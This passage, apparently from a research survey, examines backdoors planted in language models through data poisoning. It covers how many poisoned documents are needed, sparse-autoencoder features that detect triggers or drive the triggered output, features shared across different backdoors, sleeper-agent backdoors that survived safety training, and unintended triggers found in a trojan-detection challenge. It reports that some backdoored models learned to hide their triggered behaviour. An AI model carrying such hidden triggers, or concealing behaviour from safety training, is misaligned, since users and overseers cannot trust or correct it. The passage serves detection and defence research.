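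The amount of poison in Manoj and Blum's guarantee is also independent of the amount of clean data, but it grows with the richness of the collection of classifiers. The largest model here has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. The theorem gives only a sufficient amount of poison, so this result is consistent with it.

Clean training can still weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, even though the clean text presumably contained no examples of the trigger followed by a normal continuation. The weights that store the backdoor also serve other purposes, and training for those purposes can disturb it.

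### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

A backdoored model detects the trigger and then changes its output, and different internal features can handle each step. Antoun and colleagues studied this in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers planted harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

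They trained sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features, and looked for those active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or plain translation requests. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, some features separated the two groups perfectly or almost perfectly. Many of these had no influence on the output language. For example, when the researchers activated one perfect detector in an attention component, only 1% of clean prompts continued in French, and removing the detector did not weaken the backdoor.

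Features in the residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads and adds to, gave much more control. With autoencoders trained on text with extra triggered examples, activating one feature made the model continue 89% of clean English prompts in French, and removing the selected features reduced the share of triggered prompts that it continued in French from 82% to 3%. Removal worked just as well for German at this layer, but activating a single feature never made the model continue a clean prompt in German. With autoencoders trained for the same layer on text without any triggers, activating one feature made it continue 93% of clean prompts in German. The earlier failure therefore cannot be due only to the shortage of German in the model's training text, which was less than 1% German, as Antoun and colleagues suggest.

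Earlier studies of the same models found that the triggers take over components that already handle language. Training must therefore teach the model to recognise the trigger string, but it can connect that string to an ability the model already has. This is a weaker link to adversarial examples than a shared cause would be, because the model still learns its response to the string from the poisoned data.

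In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare had at least one feature that detected both the French and German triggers. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such feature in ten layers. The two triggers are similar strings, so a shared feature could simply respond to unusual Latin-sounding words.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for features common to more varied backdoors. The triggers included odd strings, a phrase about OpenAI and a stated country. The behaviours included obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and giving unsafe advice. For each backdoor, they gave the poisoned and clean models the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity differed most.

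Five features appeared in the lists of at least two of the three backdoors used for the search. With about 65,000 features, random lists would almost never overlap. The researchers then tested the five on other backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of the country backdoor by 79%, of the refusal backdoor by 44%, and of a backdoor that misjudged film reviews by 96%. A review backdoor that an attacker had written directly into the weights was less affected, with a 42% reduction. Activating the same feature produced unsafe advice on only 13% of clean prompts, while activating another produced it on 78%, though suppressing that other feature did little.

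This is the closest evidence that string and situation triggers share a mechanism, but the situation trigger used here is a doubtful example of one. The prompts state the country in a fixed form, such as "Country: Singapore", which a model could treat as a string. A better test would mention in passing that the user lives in Singapore.

The comparison with a clean base model also doesn't establish what the five features represent. They might respond to the trigger, to the change of behaviour, or to something that fine-tuning changes in general. Controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help tell these possibilities apart. In their weight comparison, refusal words ranked highest for a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests. The same words ranked almost as high for a control that always refused, when both had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds small low-rank changes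 to the weights.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that blocking the shared features during fine-tuning on poisoned data could weaken the country backdoor. Its success rate fell from 89% to 2% in one Qwen model but only from 32% to 29% in a small Gemma model, so the mechanism is not the same in every model.

### Adversarial training and unintended triggers

Text has no natural equivalent of the perturbation budget used for images, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Adversarial training of a language model therefore usually means finding prompts that cause unwanted behaviour and training the model to respond well to them.

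Hubinger and colleagues applied such training to backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived it, as well as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In some cases the models learned to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

The reliability view suggests a reason. If the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, training supplies counterexamples for everything except the real trigger. In the whale experiment, the questions about other kinds of music also serve as counterexamples. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Souly and colleagues found that heavy poisoning made their model respond to some strings that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text quickly corrected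 this, while the real trigger weakened much more slowly.

This resembles the image experiments in which adversarial training strengthened patches that the permitted changes could not hide. It is only an analogy, because the poisoned data in those experiments was present during adversarial training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove an existing backdoor.

Later results make the persistence look less general. Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive fine-tuning. They also cite a study in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but most that unlocked harmful answers did not. They caution that these experiments used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning, and that the setting of *Sleeper Agents* may be more realistic.

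The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gives more direct evidence about the link with adversarial examples. Participants received poisoned language models and the harmful texts their backdoors produced, and had to find the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that many other strings also produced these texts, and that participants struggled to tell these unintended triggers from the real ones.

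*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from one participant's entries. The best run used a search that replaces tokens guided by gradients, and the strings it found produced the planted text 98.7% of the time. But those strings scored only 0.167 for similarity to the true triggers, compared with 0.14 for random sentences from the same kind of text as the triggers. Three weaker searches produced the planted text less than 6% of the time.

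These unintended strings resemble the alternative triggers found in poisoned image classifiers. In both cases, some may be ordinary adversarial inputs that do not use the backdoor. The participants searched for any input that produces a given output, which is by definition a targeted adversarial attack.

As with images, the same search on an unpoisoned model would be a useful control. Researchers could then use a feature analysis like that of Antoun and colleagues to test whether the unintended strings activate the features that detect the real trigger, the features that control the response, or neither.
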